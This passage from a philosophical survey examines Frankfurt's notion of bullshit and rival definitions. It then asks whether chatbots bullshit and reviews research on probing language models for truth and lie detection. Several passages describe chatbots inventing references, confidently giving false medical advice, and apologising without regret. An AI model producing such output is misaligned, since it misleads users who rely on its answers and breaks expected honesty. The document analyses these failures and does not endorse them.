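Pascal wasn't lying, since she did feel terrible. As Frankfurt reads the story, Wittgenstein objected that she had described her feeling very specifically without trying to get the description right. Frankfurt concludes that indifference to how things really are is "of the essence of bullshit".

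But twenty pages later, Frankfurt writes that the bullshitter's "only indispensably distinctive characteristic" is that he misrepresents what he is up to. That is hard to apply to Pascal. She was presumably trying to be colourful, and had no need to hide her ignorance of how injured dogs feel, because nobody would have expected her to know.

One could avoid this problem by denying that Pascal was bullshitting. Frankfurt finds Wittgenstein's reaction absurdly intolerant, and he attributes the verdict to Wittgenstein as Pascal portrays him. He also discusses bull sessions, in which friends try out opinions about religion, politics or sex without committing themselves to what they say. Like bullshit, such talk is partly unconcerned with truth, but it isn't bullshit, because nobody pretends to be speaking in earnest. Pascal's remark looks more like this, which would make it a strange example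 on which to base a definition of bullshit.

The other option is to drop the requirement that the speaker intend to deceive, and to count indifference to the truth as enough for bullshit. Hicks, Humphries and Slater keep both options, calling bullshit "hard" if the speaker intends to mislead people about what he is up to and "soft" if he doesn't.

If bullshit requires deception, the bullshitter is also closer to the liar. The New Republic's *On Bullshit*, a review of the book, argues that he is a liar "at the meta-level" because he has to hide his indifference. One possible reply is that the man with the empty pocket who claims to have twenty dollars says nothing about his own beliefs, so he misleads his listener about them but arguably doesn't lie about them. The politician likewise never says that she has checked the crime figures.

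### Advertisers and others who know the facts

Frankfurt regards advertising, public relations and politics as full of classic examples of bullshit. He also associates bullshit with laxity, yet advertisers use market research and psychological testing to get every word right. Prospect's *It’s all bullshit* (2025) resolves this apparent contradiction by locating the laxity in advertisers' attitude to truth, however carefully they work.

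But advertisers often know the truth about their product. In a 2002 passage quoted in *Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars* (Stokke and Fallis, 2025), Frankfurt presumes that advertisers generally decide what to say without caring what the truth is, so they are bullshitting. He accepts that they are also lying if they know that what they say is false. Stokke and Fallis give the example of a Fourth of July orator who has researched George Washington's life, firmly disbelieves the story that he chopped down a cherry tree, and tells it anyway to look patriotic. A person can know a fact without caring about it, so the claim that nobody can lie and bullshit at once is wrong.

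The claim about the audience's beliefs is also doubtful. The orator may not mind whether people believe the story about the tree, but an advertiser usually wants customers to believe that the product works.

Reitsma (2025), in *Bullshitting as Deceptive Insinuation*, thinks a definition of bullshit should not start from indifference to truth. He imagines three colleagues who make a television commercial for a weight-loss pill. The commercial gives the impression that scientists have shown the pill to be safe and effective, but never says so. Ed and Winnie know this is dishonest. Edwina has been so focused on sales that she has never wondered whether the pill works. If someone then asks Ed whether the commercial is accurate and he says yes, he also lies.

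If bullshit requires ignoring the truth, only Edwina was bullshitting, although all three worked on the same commercial. Reitsma counts all three because he defines this kind of bullshit as deliberately suggesting something false without stating it. His definition fits the advertisement and the orator well, but not Pascal, who wasn't trying to suggest anything false. Reitsma openly drops part of Frankfurt's account to get a consistent definition.

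People can bullshit while taking care to say only true things. According to Briciu, Thomas Carson counts some evasive answers as bullshit, though other philosophers don't share his intuition. A student who can't explain the causes of a war in an exam might fill the page with other facts about the period, using only facts she is sure of because the examiner deducts marks for errors. Many people would call her answer bullshit, even though she cared whether every sentence was true. *What's Wrong with Bullshit* (2024), which defends a definition based on the output, mentions graphs that are literally true but present data deceptively.

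Frankfurt could reply that the student is still indifferent to truth, because she checks her facts only to avoid losing marks. He allows that a bullshitter may look at the facts when they affect his chances of getting away with what he says. But if caring about truth only as a means to something else counts as indifference, most liars are indifferent too. Frankfurt himself thinks that hardly anyone lies purely for the love of it. People lie to make a sale or avoid an argument, and would often be just as happy telling the truth if it served them equally well. Don Fallis concluded in 2015 that ordinary liars are bullshitting, which leaves little of the contrast Frankfurt wanted to draw.

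### Indifference to the question

In 2017 Stokke and Fallis proposed a different account of what bullshitters are indifferent to. They treat conversation as a joint inquiry, in which people share true information by answering particular questions. A bullshitter, they say, doesn't care about making progress on those questions.

The exam student fits this because, although she cares whether her sentences are true, she doesn't care whether they answer the question. The orator with the cherry tree fits too, because he isn't interested in settling anything about Washington's childhood. Most liars don't fit, because they want their audience to accept a particular answer. In one of Stokke and Fallis' examples, Louise wants to sell Tom an umbrella, so she tells him that it always rains in Chicago at the time of year he is going. She believes the opposite, but she wants him to accept her answer to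 a question about the weather.

This account restores the contrast with lying and deals with the careful student better than Frankfurt's does. But Louise is a difficulty for it, because she closely resembles Frankfurt's advertisers, whom he regards as bullshitting. Stokke and Fallis take this seriously in their 2025 paper and compare her with Jerry, who would rather watch television than go to Ben's for dinner and so says that he is eating with his mother. Both are lying, but some people feel that only Louise is also bullshitting.

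To explain this, they explore a test of whether the truth guides a speaker. The truth doesn't guide her if she would say the same thing for the same reasons whether or not she believed it. Louise fails the test because she would talk about the rain to sell the umbrella even if she thought it rained all the time. Jerry passes, since if he really were having dinner with his mother, he would say so because it was true.

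The test also explains how someone can bullshit with a sentence she knows to be true. Suppose the politician has read the latest crime figures and knows that the town has the lowest crime, but would have used the line anyway to seem fond of the place. She is still bullshitting, because her knowledge had no influence on what she said.

Stokke and Fallis admit that the test is hard to apply. A critic could ask why, if the claim about rain had been true, Louise wouldn't also have made it for that reason. And if Jerry's overriding aim was to avoid the dinner, he was arguably bullshitting after all. The verdict depends on what speakers would have done in other circumstances, which they may not know themselves.

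### Cohen's unclarifiable text

In *Deeper into Bullshit*, his 2002 reply to Frankfurt, the philosopher G. A. Cohen avoids this problem by looking for the fault in the text. He is interested in academic writing that is *unclarifiable*, meaning that any clear version of it is no longer recognisable as what the author said. He exempts good poetry, which may be unclarifiable but stimulates thought.

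An honest person can produce bullshit in Cohen's sense. As an example, Cohen quotes a sentence by the French philosopher Étienne Balibar about dialectic and class struggle, and adds that he knows Balibar to be an honest thinker. A student who sincerely repeats such a sentence also utters bullshit without being indifferent to truth. Someone who doesn't care about truth but says something clear and true hasn't produced bullshit in this sense.

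Cohen, crediting Arthur Brown, proposes that a text is unclear if adding or removing a "not" makes no difference to how plausible it is. This test wrongly counts some clear sentences as unclear. "The number of books in the British Library is even" and its negation are both clear, but they are equally plausible to anyone who hasn't counted the books. The test seems to work only for readers who know enough about the subject to expect one answer over the other, so a novice could easily mistake their own ignorance for a fault in the text.

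In his reply, as Prospect reports it, Frankfurt concentrates on the word "clear", which Cohen declines to define. He asks how unclear a text has to be, and how anyone could establish that it is unclear by nature. A difficult text may look like nonsense because it is original, and scholars may explain it later. This is a good objection to calling a text unclarifiable too soon, but it doesn't show that there are no unclarifiable texts.

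The two definitions are compatible. Cohen says that he and Frankfurt are describing different things, and *The weaponization of bullshit* (2022), a post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, suggests there may be other kinds of bullshit that neither definition covers. Cohen himself mentions arguments that grossly disregard logic or evidence, and speculation that nobody could check.

Readers can see a text but not the process that produced it, which gives Cohen a practical reason to criticise texts and not their authors. His definition doesn't require a judgment about that process, as Frankfurt's does. But it doesn't apply to the story of John Major and the pond, because every sentence in that story is clear.

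## Whether a chatbot can bullshit

Frankfurt's bullshitters are all people who could have cared whether what they said was true. It isn't obvious that a computer program can fail to care in the same sense. Writers nevertheless applied the word "bullshit" to ChatGPT almost as soon as OpenAI released it in November 2022. Wyatt's talk on the debate that followed, *Output first*, lists seven early examples, including pieces by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor in 2022 and by Bergstrom and Ogbunu in 2023.

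Another came from Ethan Mollick, who teaches management. In a 2022 passage that Fisher quotes, he called ChatGPT "a consummate bullshitter" and said that he meant this technically. If someone asked it how we know that dinosaurs had a civilisation, he wrote, it would make up the evidence. But Mollick explained bullshit as convincing nonsense without any truth in it, whereas Frankfurt's bullshitter may say something true. Much of the later disagreement about chatbots is over whether the word should refer to a fault in the text, as Mollick used it, or to an attitude in the speaker, as Frankfurt did.

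### Soft and hard bullshit

Hicks, Humphries and Slater started most of the current debate with their 2024 paper "ChatGPT is bullshit". They define bullshit as any utterance whose speaker is indifferent to its truth. They call it hard bullshit if it is also intended to mislead people about the speaker's agenda, and soft bullshit if it is not.

Hicks and colleagues want the broader category partly because of advertisements. Frankfurt discusses Marlboro adverts that present smokers as being as brave as cowboys. They doubt that the advertisers were pretending to believe this, since everyone expects adverts to exaggerate. The broader category is also useful when we can see that someone doesn't care about the truth but can't tell whether he is trying to hide it.

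Their argument that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit goes as follows:

1. Either ChatGPT has intentions or it doesn't.
2. If it has none, then it doesn't intend to convey truths.
3. If it has some, they match its design. Its designers built it to produce text like a human's, which means text that is convincing, whether or not it is accurate. So it still doesn't intend to convey truths.
4. Either way, it is indifferent to the truth of what it produces.

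The last step needs more support, because a liar doesn't intend to convey truths either. Hicks and colleagues add that ChatGPT presumably can't care about hiding the truth, since it can't care about anything. And if it does have aims, but aims only to produce plausible text, it has no reason to avoid true sentences. It will produce many, because people write true sentences more often than chance would predict. Human bullshitters also include some truths to be more convincing, so often being right doesn't prove that a speaker cares about the truth.

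Hicks and colleagues agree that it would be absurd to call a rock a bullshitter, even though a rock can't care about anything either. But they say that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces meaningful sentences and appears to be telling people things. A book contains meaningful sentences too, but its author wrote them, whereas no user or designer chooses ChatGPT's words. They add that ChatGPT's design, unlike that of a pen or a dictionary, makes bullshit effective.

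This reply deals with rocks but not with talking instruments. The speaking clock, a telephone service that announces the time, also produces meaningful sentences that nobody chooses during the call. It has no intentions, so it can't intend to convey truths or care about hiding them. But nobody would call its announcement bullshit. The obvious explanation is that engineers built the clock to be accurate. If so, a lack of intentions isn't enough to show that ChatGPT bullshits, and step 2 needs the same premise about design as step 3. The whole argument then depends on whether ChatGPT's designers built it to be convincing rather than accurate.

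Hicks and colleagues also call ChatGPT a "bullshit machine", meaning that the person using it is the bullshitter. They imagine a student who uses it to write an essay and doesn't care whether the essay is true, as long as it is on topic and the marker thinks an attentive person wrote it. They find this description incomplete because it would also fit a pen, which, unlike ChatGPT, adds nothing of its own. They place ChatGPT somewhere between a pen and a person who bullshits on their own initiative.

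The description fits the student but not a patient who asks ChatGPT whether two medicines are safe together. The patient cares about the truth and is the audience, so if anyone is bullshitting, it must be the program or the people who made it. According to *Machine Bullshit* (2025), Bergstrom defines language models' bullshit by their designers' intent because he thinks that AI has no beliefs in any meaningful sense. *Machine Bullshit* itself treats AI systems as agents that can bullshit in Frankfurt's full sense.

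### An intention to mislead

Hicks and colleagues are less confident that ChatGPT produces hard bullshit, because that requires something like an intention to mislead. They think its function might supply one. Developers repeatedly adjust a model towards output that scores well, which resembles how breeders select animals. Some philosophers think this kind of selection gives human and animal mental states their aims. If those philosophers are right, ChatGPT's function of imitating human speech may amount to an intention to pass for a being with beliefs and intentions.

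Hicks and colleagues also use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and wants. Chess players do this when they expect a program to protect its queen. Hicks and colleagues think we will predict ChatGPT badly if we suppose that it wants to tell the truth, and better if we suppose that it wants to seem like a person. Someone who thinks it is hallucinating will try to fix its inputs, an approach that in their view has had little success.

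The intentional stance is justified by how well it predicts behaviour, and since 2024 chatbots' behaviour has fitted less well with the view that they merely want to seem like a knowledgeable person. A system with only that aim would probably answer almost everything, as o4-mini did on short factual questions. Gemini 4 Carbon often declines hard questions and is rarely wrong when it does answer. To be right that often, it needs some way of telling which hard questions to decline, so it isn't enough for a defender to reply that a convincing person also admits ignorance sometimes.

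There is also some doubt about what ChatGPT would be misrepresenting. Frankfurt's bullshitter hides his lack of concern for the truth. In this account of hard bullshit, the pretence is that a being with beliefs produced the text, and many users know that none did. Actors also pretend to be people they aren't, and that doesn't make them bullshitters. The argument for hard bullshit is stronger if seeming like a normal conversational partner includes seeming to try to get things right, which is the impression the pond story gives.

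Hicks and colleagues accept that their case depends on controversial views about minds. But even if the program has no intentions, they argue, someone is trying to deceive the reader, which they think justifies calling the output hard bullshit. This is true of the student's essay. In the patient's case, the developers would have to be the ones trying to deceive, which means they would have to want her to be mistaken about what the program is doing, not just to have built something that sounds human.

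### What developers build chatbots to do

Hicks and colleagues base their premise about design mainly on how language models work. Because training teaches a model to continue a text in a likely way, they conclude that it was not designed to represent the world at all. They think this remains true even when the model is connected to a reliable source. For example, ChatGPT can send questions to Wolfram|Alpha, a program that computes answers from factual data. But it writes each query by estimating what a suitable query looks like, so it may send the wrong query or misinterpret the reply. In their view, it uses the source to make its answers more convincing rather than to pass on the information.

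This explains why errors survive, but it is weak evidence about the system's purpose. A trainee librarian who words a database search badly may still care about the result. The engineers presumably connected the two programs to get more correct answers.

*The Polite Liar* (2025) applies the argument to RLHF, a later stage of training. It contends that RLHF rewards fluency, helpfulness and tone, "none of which encode truth", so developers replace truth with satisfaction as the objective. It calls the result structural indifference because the indifference comes from the rewards and doesn't require the model to have an attitude.

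This claim is too strong as a description of all RLHF. If raters recognise some errors and dislike them, their ratings carry information about truth. When Chandna and colleagues repaired the faulty reading experiment, RLHF raised accuracy considerably. The claim does fit training in which the judge knows too little to spot errors, as in the original experiment.

Developers can also reward correctness more directly, for instance by running a program the model has written. Gunkel and Coghlan, whose 2025 paper Wyatt summarises, point out that models fine-tuned for correctness seem to track the truth, so it is misleading to call them wholly indifferent to it.

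*The intellectual bankruptcy of anti-AI academic alarmism* goes further in rebutting two other philosophers who apply Frankfurt's concept to these systems. It objects that the charge confuses human intent with the "accuracy-driven" nature of generative AI. That overstates the case in the other direction, because predicting text accurately isn't the same as stating facts accurately. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai.

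Defenders of the premise could reply that a model trained for correctness is still only pursuing reward, like the exam student who checks her facts to avoid losing marks. But by that standard, an accountant who gets the figures right because she is paid to is also indifferent to the truth, and so are many other people doing ordinary honest work.

A better defence is that training for correctness is uneven. It is easy to reward a model for a correct sum but hard to reward it for a correct account of a garden party in 1992. The premise could therefore be false of a model's arithmetic but nearly true of what it says about local history. If so, whether a chatbot is designed to be accurate has no single answer.

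Routledge (2025) also thinks the argument depends on what kind of function a language model has, and he draws on two philosophical accounts of function, one by Larry Wright and one by Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas. *Has the world gone botshit crazy?* concludes that the critique has implausible implications and is incoherent in its broader aims, but that the reasons it fails are instructive.

According to Wright, a thing's function is the effect that explains why it is there. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. Houkes and Vermaas connect an artefact's function to a plan for using it, which designers usually work out and pass on to users. A screwdriver is for driving screws because it comes with a plan for that use, even though people also open paint tins with it.

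On both accounts, accuracy can be one of a chatbot's several functions, so it is hard to maintain that sounding human is the only function of current chatbots. On Wright's account, a model's functions depend on why that version exists. If its developer chose it partly because it answered more questions correctly than the alternatives, then answering correctly is one of its functions. So is anything else that led the developer to choose it, which may include a reassuring tone. On the other account, a chatbot's functions depend on what developers tell people to do with it. OpenAI says it is working to make its systems "more useful and reliable", and Hicks and colleagues themselves mention plans for chatbots to replace search engines.

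None of this means that a chatbot cares about truth. A speaking clock doesn't care about truth either, but its function is to give the correct time, and that is enough for its announcements not to count as bullshit.

### Whether a program can say anything

Fisher has a more basic worry about soft bullshit. The definition concerns utterances by a speaker, and she doubts that a mindless program is a speaker.

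Fisher first considers the word "indifference". In one sense, indifference is an attitude, such as a person might have to football, and a program without a mind has no attitudes. Hicks and colleagues use the word to mean only a lack of concern. Fisher accepts this for the sake of argument, but thinks the same problem then arises with the idea of saying something. On the standard view, which she traces to the philosopher Paul Grice, someone says something only if they have the right intentions. The wind may make a sound like "shhh", and stones on a beach may spell "hi" by chance, but neither has said anything. If a language model has no intentions, it doesn't say anything either, so it can't be indifferent to the truth of what it says.

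One could reply that "say" has a looser use. Fisher allows in a footnote that we might sensibly speak of what a model says, and mean the conventional meaning of its sentences. But she thinks this doesn't help Hicks and colleagues, because they are accusing the model of an activity, and an activity needs someone to perform it. They could instead appeal to a proposal by Mallory, which they mention, that chatbots' outputs are strictly meaningless but that we can treat them, as a kind of fiction, as if they stated things. If that is right, though, "ChatGPT is bullshitting" is presumably part of the fiction too.

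*Chatbot apologies* (2025) agrees with Fisher that chatbots can't make genuine assertions but reaches almost the opposite conclusion, that the charge of bullshit fits well with this. The disagreement is partly about how strictly to read Frankfurt. If bullshitting is a defective way of asserting something, a program that can't assert can't bullshit, but if it is a convincing imitation of assertion, a program that only imitates assertion looks like a very pure case.

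Fisher thinks the comparison with human bullshitters is worth keeping because chatbots differ from the wind in two ways. Their sentences do the same job in a conversation as a person's would, and designers built chatbots to respond convincingly to questions. So she proposes a definition that doesn't mention minds or speakers, under which a program engages in *mindless bullshitting* when it answers a fact-seeking prompt with propositional content whose truth it hasn't assessed.

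"Propositional content" means something that can be true or false, such as the claim that John Major fell into a pond. A "fact-seeking prompt" is a request for reliable information. The pond story counts as bullshit because Fisher asked for facts about the incident. If she had asked for a comic short story about a prime minister, the same five paragraphs wouldn't have been bullshit.

Many requests are harder to classify. Sathyanathan and colleagues' prompts included demands for an article, with citations, in support of a false claim, which is a request partly for facts and partly for advocacy. Apologies are hard to classify for a different reason. *Chatbot apologies* points out that people don't expect an apology to track the truth in the way an assertion should, so Frankfurt's exact sense doesn't apply to a chatbot that apologises for its mistake. Fisher's definition doesn't apply either,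 because nobody asked for a fact. But many people would still call the apology bullshit, because the chatbot regrets nothing. *Chatbot apologies* suggests that we could broaden the word to cover apologies made with indifference to the moral record, or keep Frankfurt's sense and find another word for them.

Fisher leaves open whether mindless bullshitting is a kind of bullshitting or only resembles it. She suggests that the answer depends on what we want the concept to explain. A program can bullshit if the danger of bullshit comes from making claims without regard for their truth, but not if it comes from the character of the person making them.

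### What counts as checking

By Fisher's definition, a chatbot can stop bullshitting if it checks its answers. She describes several ways to build this in. The system could write a draft, compare it with online sources before the user sees it, and delete or flag anything doubtful. Or it could recognise a factual question at the start and pass it to other software. For example, ChatGPT can have Wolfram|Alpha compute the distance between two cities from their coordinates. The system could also respond with a warning or a list of authoritative sources instead of making a claim.

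Hicks and colleagues would presumably not accept that this solves the problem, since they think the model uses such sources only to sound better. Fisher answers that some attempt at verification is enough, even if it goes badly. A chatbot that consults a source and garbles it has made an error, but it still meets her requirement.

It remains unclear what counts as an attempt at verification. Suppose a chatbot writes the pond story, searches for web pages to list underneath it, and shows the story regardless of what the search finds. It has consulted outside sources but hasn't used them to assess the story. Fisher asks whether information that would confirm or refute the content *constrains* what the model outputs. This suggests that a check counts only if a bad result could have changed the answer.

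It would be too strict to also require that the information come from outside the model, because people don't meet that standard. A historian who says from memory that John Major became prime minister in 1990 isn't bullshitting, even though she consults no source. She relies on her sense of what she knows, and would say less if she felt unsure.

If a check can use the model's own information alone, Kalai and colleagues' procedure of asking a question twice and abstaining if the answers differ could also count as one. Wrong answers fail it more often than right ones, and a mismatch keeps the model from giving the answer.

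A reasonable middle position is that a model has assessed a claim if some step in the process is sensitive to whether the claim is true and can stop or change it. A model that has learned to decline when it is unsure would then meet Fisher's condition to some extent, even without a search engine. Without the requirement that the step can stop or change the claim, every language model would count as assessing its answers all the time, because the word probabilities in the basic loop also carry some information about accuracy, as Steyvers and colleagues found. In that loop, a low probability only affects which word comes next and never leads the model to withhold the answer.

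*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) explains these errors without having to settle whether they are bullshit. Hicks and colleagues describe a system that doesn't care about the facts, whereas the paper argues that the relevant facts cannot affect how the answer is produced or corrected. Different additions to the system would give different facts an influence on the answer. A search tool, for example, gives it access to records, so evidence that search reduces hallucinations doesn't show what a camera or a laboratory experiment would contribute.

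It applies the same reasoning to feedback, which helps most when it comes quickly and is clearly linked to a particular failure. A robot that breaks a glass can get such feedback. A chatbot can learn much less about the facts from delayed approval or from figures on how long people kept talking to it. If it wrongly tells a patient that two medicines are safe together, she may fall ill a week later without anyone connecting her illness to the conversation.

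This account has the advantage of predicting which errors a change to a chatbot should reduce. Letting it search the web should help with the pond question, because a newspaper would have reported the fall, but should do little for questions that no record answers. The account also explains why the same chatbot can be more careful about code than about garden parties. This suggests that we don't need the word "bullshit" to explain the errors, though it may still have value as criticism.

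### Judging the text

If bullshit depends on how the program produced an answer, then right answers can be bullshit too. Hicks and colleagues accept this and write that ChatGPT is bullshitting "even when it's right". *The nature of bullshit*, a lesson from the online course The Bullshit Machines, likewise argues that a model that invents something isn't malfunctioning, because it is designed to guess and sound confident.

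Gunkel and Coghlan object that a useful account should count some outputs as bullshit and not others. Wyatt illustrates this with two cases. He asks ChatGPT for five recent articles on a theory of truth, and none of the five it lists exists. He also asks Claude to review a draft paper as a tough referee would, and it finds serious flaws that he had missed. He would call the list bullshit but not the review, whereas Hicks and colleagues have to call both bullshit.

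Gunkel and Coghlan therefore propose judging the output by flaws such as "falsity, exaggeration, illogicality, damning shallowness, and pseudo-profundity". One further reason they give is that models trained for correctness still produce text with these flaws, and an output-based account can explain why some of that text is bullshit without claiming that the models are indifferent to truth. Another is that this account avoids comparing a program with a human bullshitter, who could have cared about the truth.

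The selectivity objection is weaker than it looks. Hicks and colleagues follow Frankfurt, who allowed that bullshit could be true. Wyatt himself admits that the reasons aren't decisive, and that a more sophisticated account of the process might be selective too. Fisher's account is arguably selective, because it doesn't count answers that the system has checked as bullshit, and it was designed to avoid treating the program as a person. Routledge complains that Fisher, Tigard, and Gunkel and Coghlan address the argument of Hicks and colleagues on its own terms only partly or not at all. That seems fair here, since adopting a new definition doesn't reveal a mistake in an argument that used the old one.

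Output-based accounts have one practical advantage, which is that a reader can inspect an answer but can rarely find out whether the system checked it. Cova and Wyatt provide a detailed definition, while Gunkel and Coghlan do not.

Cova (2024) starts from a restaurant menu that describes sardines in oil as "the Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence". In Cova's view, the name is bullshit because it is much less impressive than it first appears. Yet it is neither false nor careless about the facts, and someone who knows such menus could guess from it roughly what the dish contains.

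He defines an assertion as bullshit if it seems at first to make an interesting contribution to some inquiry, but a minimally competent inquirer who looked more closely would find that contribution much less interesting. An interesting contribution answers a question that matters to the people involved, in a way that is surprising or illuminating. A minimally competent inquirer understands the terms, can spot obvious fallacies, and knows what most people in their community know. To look closely is to work out what the assertion means and use easily accessible information to check whether it is nontrivial and either true or at least reasonably supported.

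Wyatt wants to keep the idea but give a simpler account of it. For him, an assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it furthers none of the inquiry's aims. He lists features that make this more likely, including being trivial, irrelevant, vague, inaccurate or made up.

The simpler version has trouble with Cova's example. Wyatt says that the name of the dish doesn't help the customer decide what to order. But "Prince of the Seas" does suggest seafood, which is useful to someone who is allergic to it. If furthering even one aim is enough to keep a statement from being bullshit, the menu might not be bullshit. Cova avoids this problem because he asks only whether the contribution is much less interesting than it seemed.

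### An invented reference and a specialist's error

Both definitions give the expected verdict on an invented reference. The title seems to answer the user's question. Anyone who can use a library catalogue will discover that there is no such article, so it fails on closer inspection, as Cova requires. It also does nothing for someone who wants articles to read, which is all that Wyatt asks. (There can be exceptions. If the invented article has a real author who works on the subject, the reference might lead the user to something good.)

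Suppose a chatbot tells a patient that two medicines are safe together because different liver enzymes break them down. In fact, one of the medicines blocks the enzyme that breaks down the other, but only a specialist would know this. The only published report of the interaction is in a journal the patient has never heard of.

An ordinary person who inspects this claim as Cova describes will probably find nothing wrong with it. They can learn what an enzyme is and confirm that the liver breaks down medicines, and the claim will still look informative. By Cova's definition, then, it isn't bullshit, although it is false and dangerous. He could reply that a minimally competent inquirer should know what most people in the relevant community know, and that the community here is pharmacologists. But then the same sentence is bullshit when a pharmacologist hears it and not when the patient does.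 Either way, his definition covers only what someone with basic knowledge can expose, so it leaves out the errors that novices most need protection from.

Wyatt's definition does cover the claim, because a false answer doesn't help the patient find out whether the medicines are safe. But it also covers many honest mistakes. The politician who praised the town sincerely relied on last year's crime figures. Her statement was false and didn't help anyone who wanted to know the current ranking, so it was bullshit by Wyatt's definition, though most people would say she was simply wrong. The definition excludes a mistake only if it happens to help, as when a false hypothesis leads scientists to a useful experiment.

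Wyatt can soften this result because he separates bullshit from bullshitting. For him, someone is bullshitting if they are carrying out a process that produces bullshit more often than not, such as writing a script for a car commercial. Reading police statistics isn't such a process, so the politician produced bullshit without bullshitting. But his account still puts her honest mistake in the same category as an invented reference. So does Cova's definition, since anyone could have looked up the new figures.

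The table compares the four definitions. It treats the first three cases as answers from a chatbot with no check of any kind.

| Case | Hicks and colleagues | Fisher | Cova | Wyatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The capital of France is Paris" | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Invented reference | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| False claim about the medicines | Yes | Yes | Not for laypeople | Yes |
| The same claim, taken from a bad source that the chatbot consulted | Yes | No | Not for laypeople | Yes |
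| The politician's honest mistake | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Fisher wrote her definition for programs, but she says that people who sincerely repeat what they learned from poor evidence aren't bullshitters, which determines the answer in the last row. Only her account, of the four, distinguishes a chatbot that consulted a bad source from one that made something up. The difference doesn't matter to the patient, but it does to an engineer, who would replace the source in the first case and add a check in the second.

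An attraction of Wyatt's account of bullshitting is that error rates can help settle whether it applies. On SimpleQA, for example, o4-mini was wrong most of the time. If a wrong answer to such a question furthers none of the user's aims, o4-mini was carrying out a process that mostly produces bullshit, and so it was bullshitting. GPT-5 was wrong in just under half of the answers it gave, so by this standard it was not bullshitting. But the result depends on which questions count as part of the same process. If we include everyday questions along with the hard ones, o4-mini may well not have been bullshitting either.

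Wyatt concludes that language models are bullshitters in some contexts and not in others, which is more accurate than calling ChatGPT a bullshitter. He imagines a model trained only on medical articles that has learned to answer every question. If someone asks it when Sally Hemings was born, it is disposed to produce bullshit. A model trained on a great deal of early American history, which answers only when it has information on the topic, would not be disposed to bullshit in reply.

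Tigard (2025), in *On bullshit, large language models, and the need to curb your enthusiasm*, asks when it is a good idea to call bullshit on an AI program. He thinks people who do so must understand how language models function and what they produce, and be able to recognise bullshit. A novice will find it hard to recognise bullshit under any of these definitions, because she can't see whether the chatbot checked its claim about the two medicines, and she would need to know some pharmacology to judge the claim itself.

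## Measuring whether models are indifferent to truth

Hicks and colleagues infer ChatGPT's indifference to truth from how its developers built it. Other researchers have tried to measure such indifference by comparing a model's claims with its beliefs. A speaker is sincere if her claims follow her beliefs and lying if they reliably contradict them. If her claims are largely unrelated to her beliefs, she is indifferent in something close to Frankfurt's sense. To apply this test, researchers need something in the model that can stand in for a belief, and it is doubtful whether they have found it.

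### Whether models can tell true from false

The simplest way to find out what a model believes is to ask it. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters answer questions. They then showed each model one of its own answers, asked whether it was true or false, and recorded the probability the model gave to "true". Answers that the largest model gave more than 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers overall. It judged short answers better if it first saw five of its own attempts at the question. But the models needed worked examples to judge answers well, and without them the probabilities mostly stayed near 50%.

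Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict whether they would get a question right, without reference to any particular answer. Each model attempted every trivia question 30 times, and the researchers trained it to predict the share of correct attempts. They then paired new trivia questions, one that the largest model could usually answer and one that it usually couldn't. The model predicted a higher share for the first about 86% of the time, where chance is 50%. The figure was 93% on arithmetic, which this training had not covered, but only 61% on completing stories.

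A model could predict its own success well just by learning which questions are hard for everyone. To test this, the researchers compared two models of similar ability trained on different data. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's, so the predictions depended at least partly on information about the model itself. These models are old, but Gemini 4 Carbon's record on hard questions suggests that some current models have similar information and can act on it.

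Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, examined the numbers a model computes as it reads a sentence. Each layer of the model turns every word into a new list of several thousand numbers. Azaria and Mitchell gave two models 6,084 simple statements, such as "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba", about half of them false, and recorded the numbers from one layer. They then trained a small separate program, called a *probe*, to label each statement true or false from these numbers alone. They always tested the probe on a topic left out of its training, so it couldn't succeed by learning facts about that topic. On average, it was right 71% of the time with one model and 83% with the other. When they asked the first model directly, its answers were barely better than guesses.

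Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt this probe for a larger model. On the same kind of statement, it was right 69–97% of the time, depending on the topic and the layer. They then tested it on negated statements. A probe that detects truth should label "The earth orbits the sun" as true and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" as false. But on negated statements the probes were right only 37–56% of the time, and five of the six did worse than a coin toss. Training new probes on the affirmative versions of the test statements and on negated statements about another topic raised the accuracy only to 53–63%.

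They also tested a method by Burns and colleagues that doesn't require labeling statements as true or false. It trains the probe on pairs of a statement and its negation, so that the probabilities it assigns to the two add up to about 1 and one of them is close to 0. The probes met these requirements almost perfectly but were right only 50–57% of the time. In two of the three layers, they had learned to spot negations, giving affirmative sentences probabilities close to 1 and negated ones probabilities close to 0. This pattern meets both requirements regardless of which sentences are true.

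Better training data solves part of the problem. In *Truth is Universal* (2024), a probe trained on both affirmative and negated statements about one topic also worked on other topics. But Levinstein and Herrmann object more generally that researchers can train a probe only on statements they already know to be true or false. Nearly every true statement in such a collection is also widely believed, easy to look up and written in the style of an encyclopedia, so a probe that detected one of these properties instead of truth could score just as well. It might then fail on the claim about the two medicines, which is false but reads like a textbook.

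Later work partly supports this worry. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested several kinds of probe, including Azaria and Mitchell's, on statements before and after various changes. It concludes that models' representations of truthfulness rely on superficial resemblance. If so, a probe may work on a fact in its usual wording but fail when the wording is unusual.

A probe's failure doesn't prove that the model has no beliefs. Tracking the truth could help a model predict text, though some critics argue that a program that only predicts the next word can't track the truth at all. Levinstein and Herrmann answer these critics by comparing the model to an investor who may care only about her returns but still needs accurate beliefs about companies to earn them. In Azaria and Mitchell's example, a text that has just said the sun orbits the Earth is fairly likely to go on to call this an old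 misconception, while a text that has said the Earth orbits the sun may go on to discuss other planets.

But tracking the truth doesn't always help a model predict text, since people also repeat popular misconceptions and build on them. Levinstein and Herrmann therefore treat whether models have beliefs as a largely empirical question.

### Having information and using it

Even a very accurate probe might not reveal what a model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a man whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. The man can forecast prices well by reversing everything his uncle tells him, but his uncle doesn't believe these forecasts and invests according to his own. A probe might likewise extract information that the model never uses.

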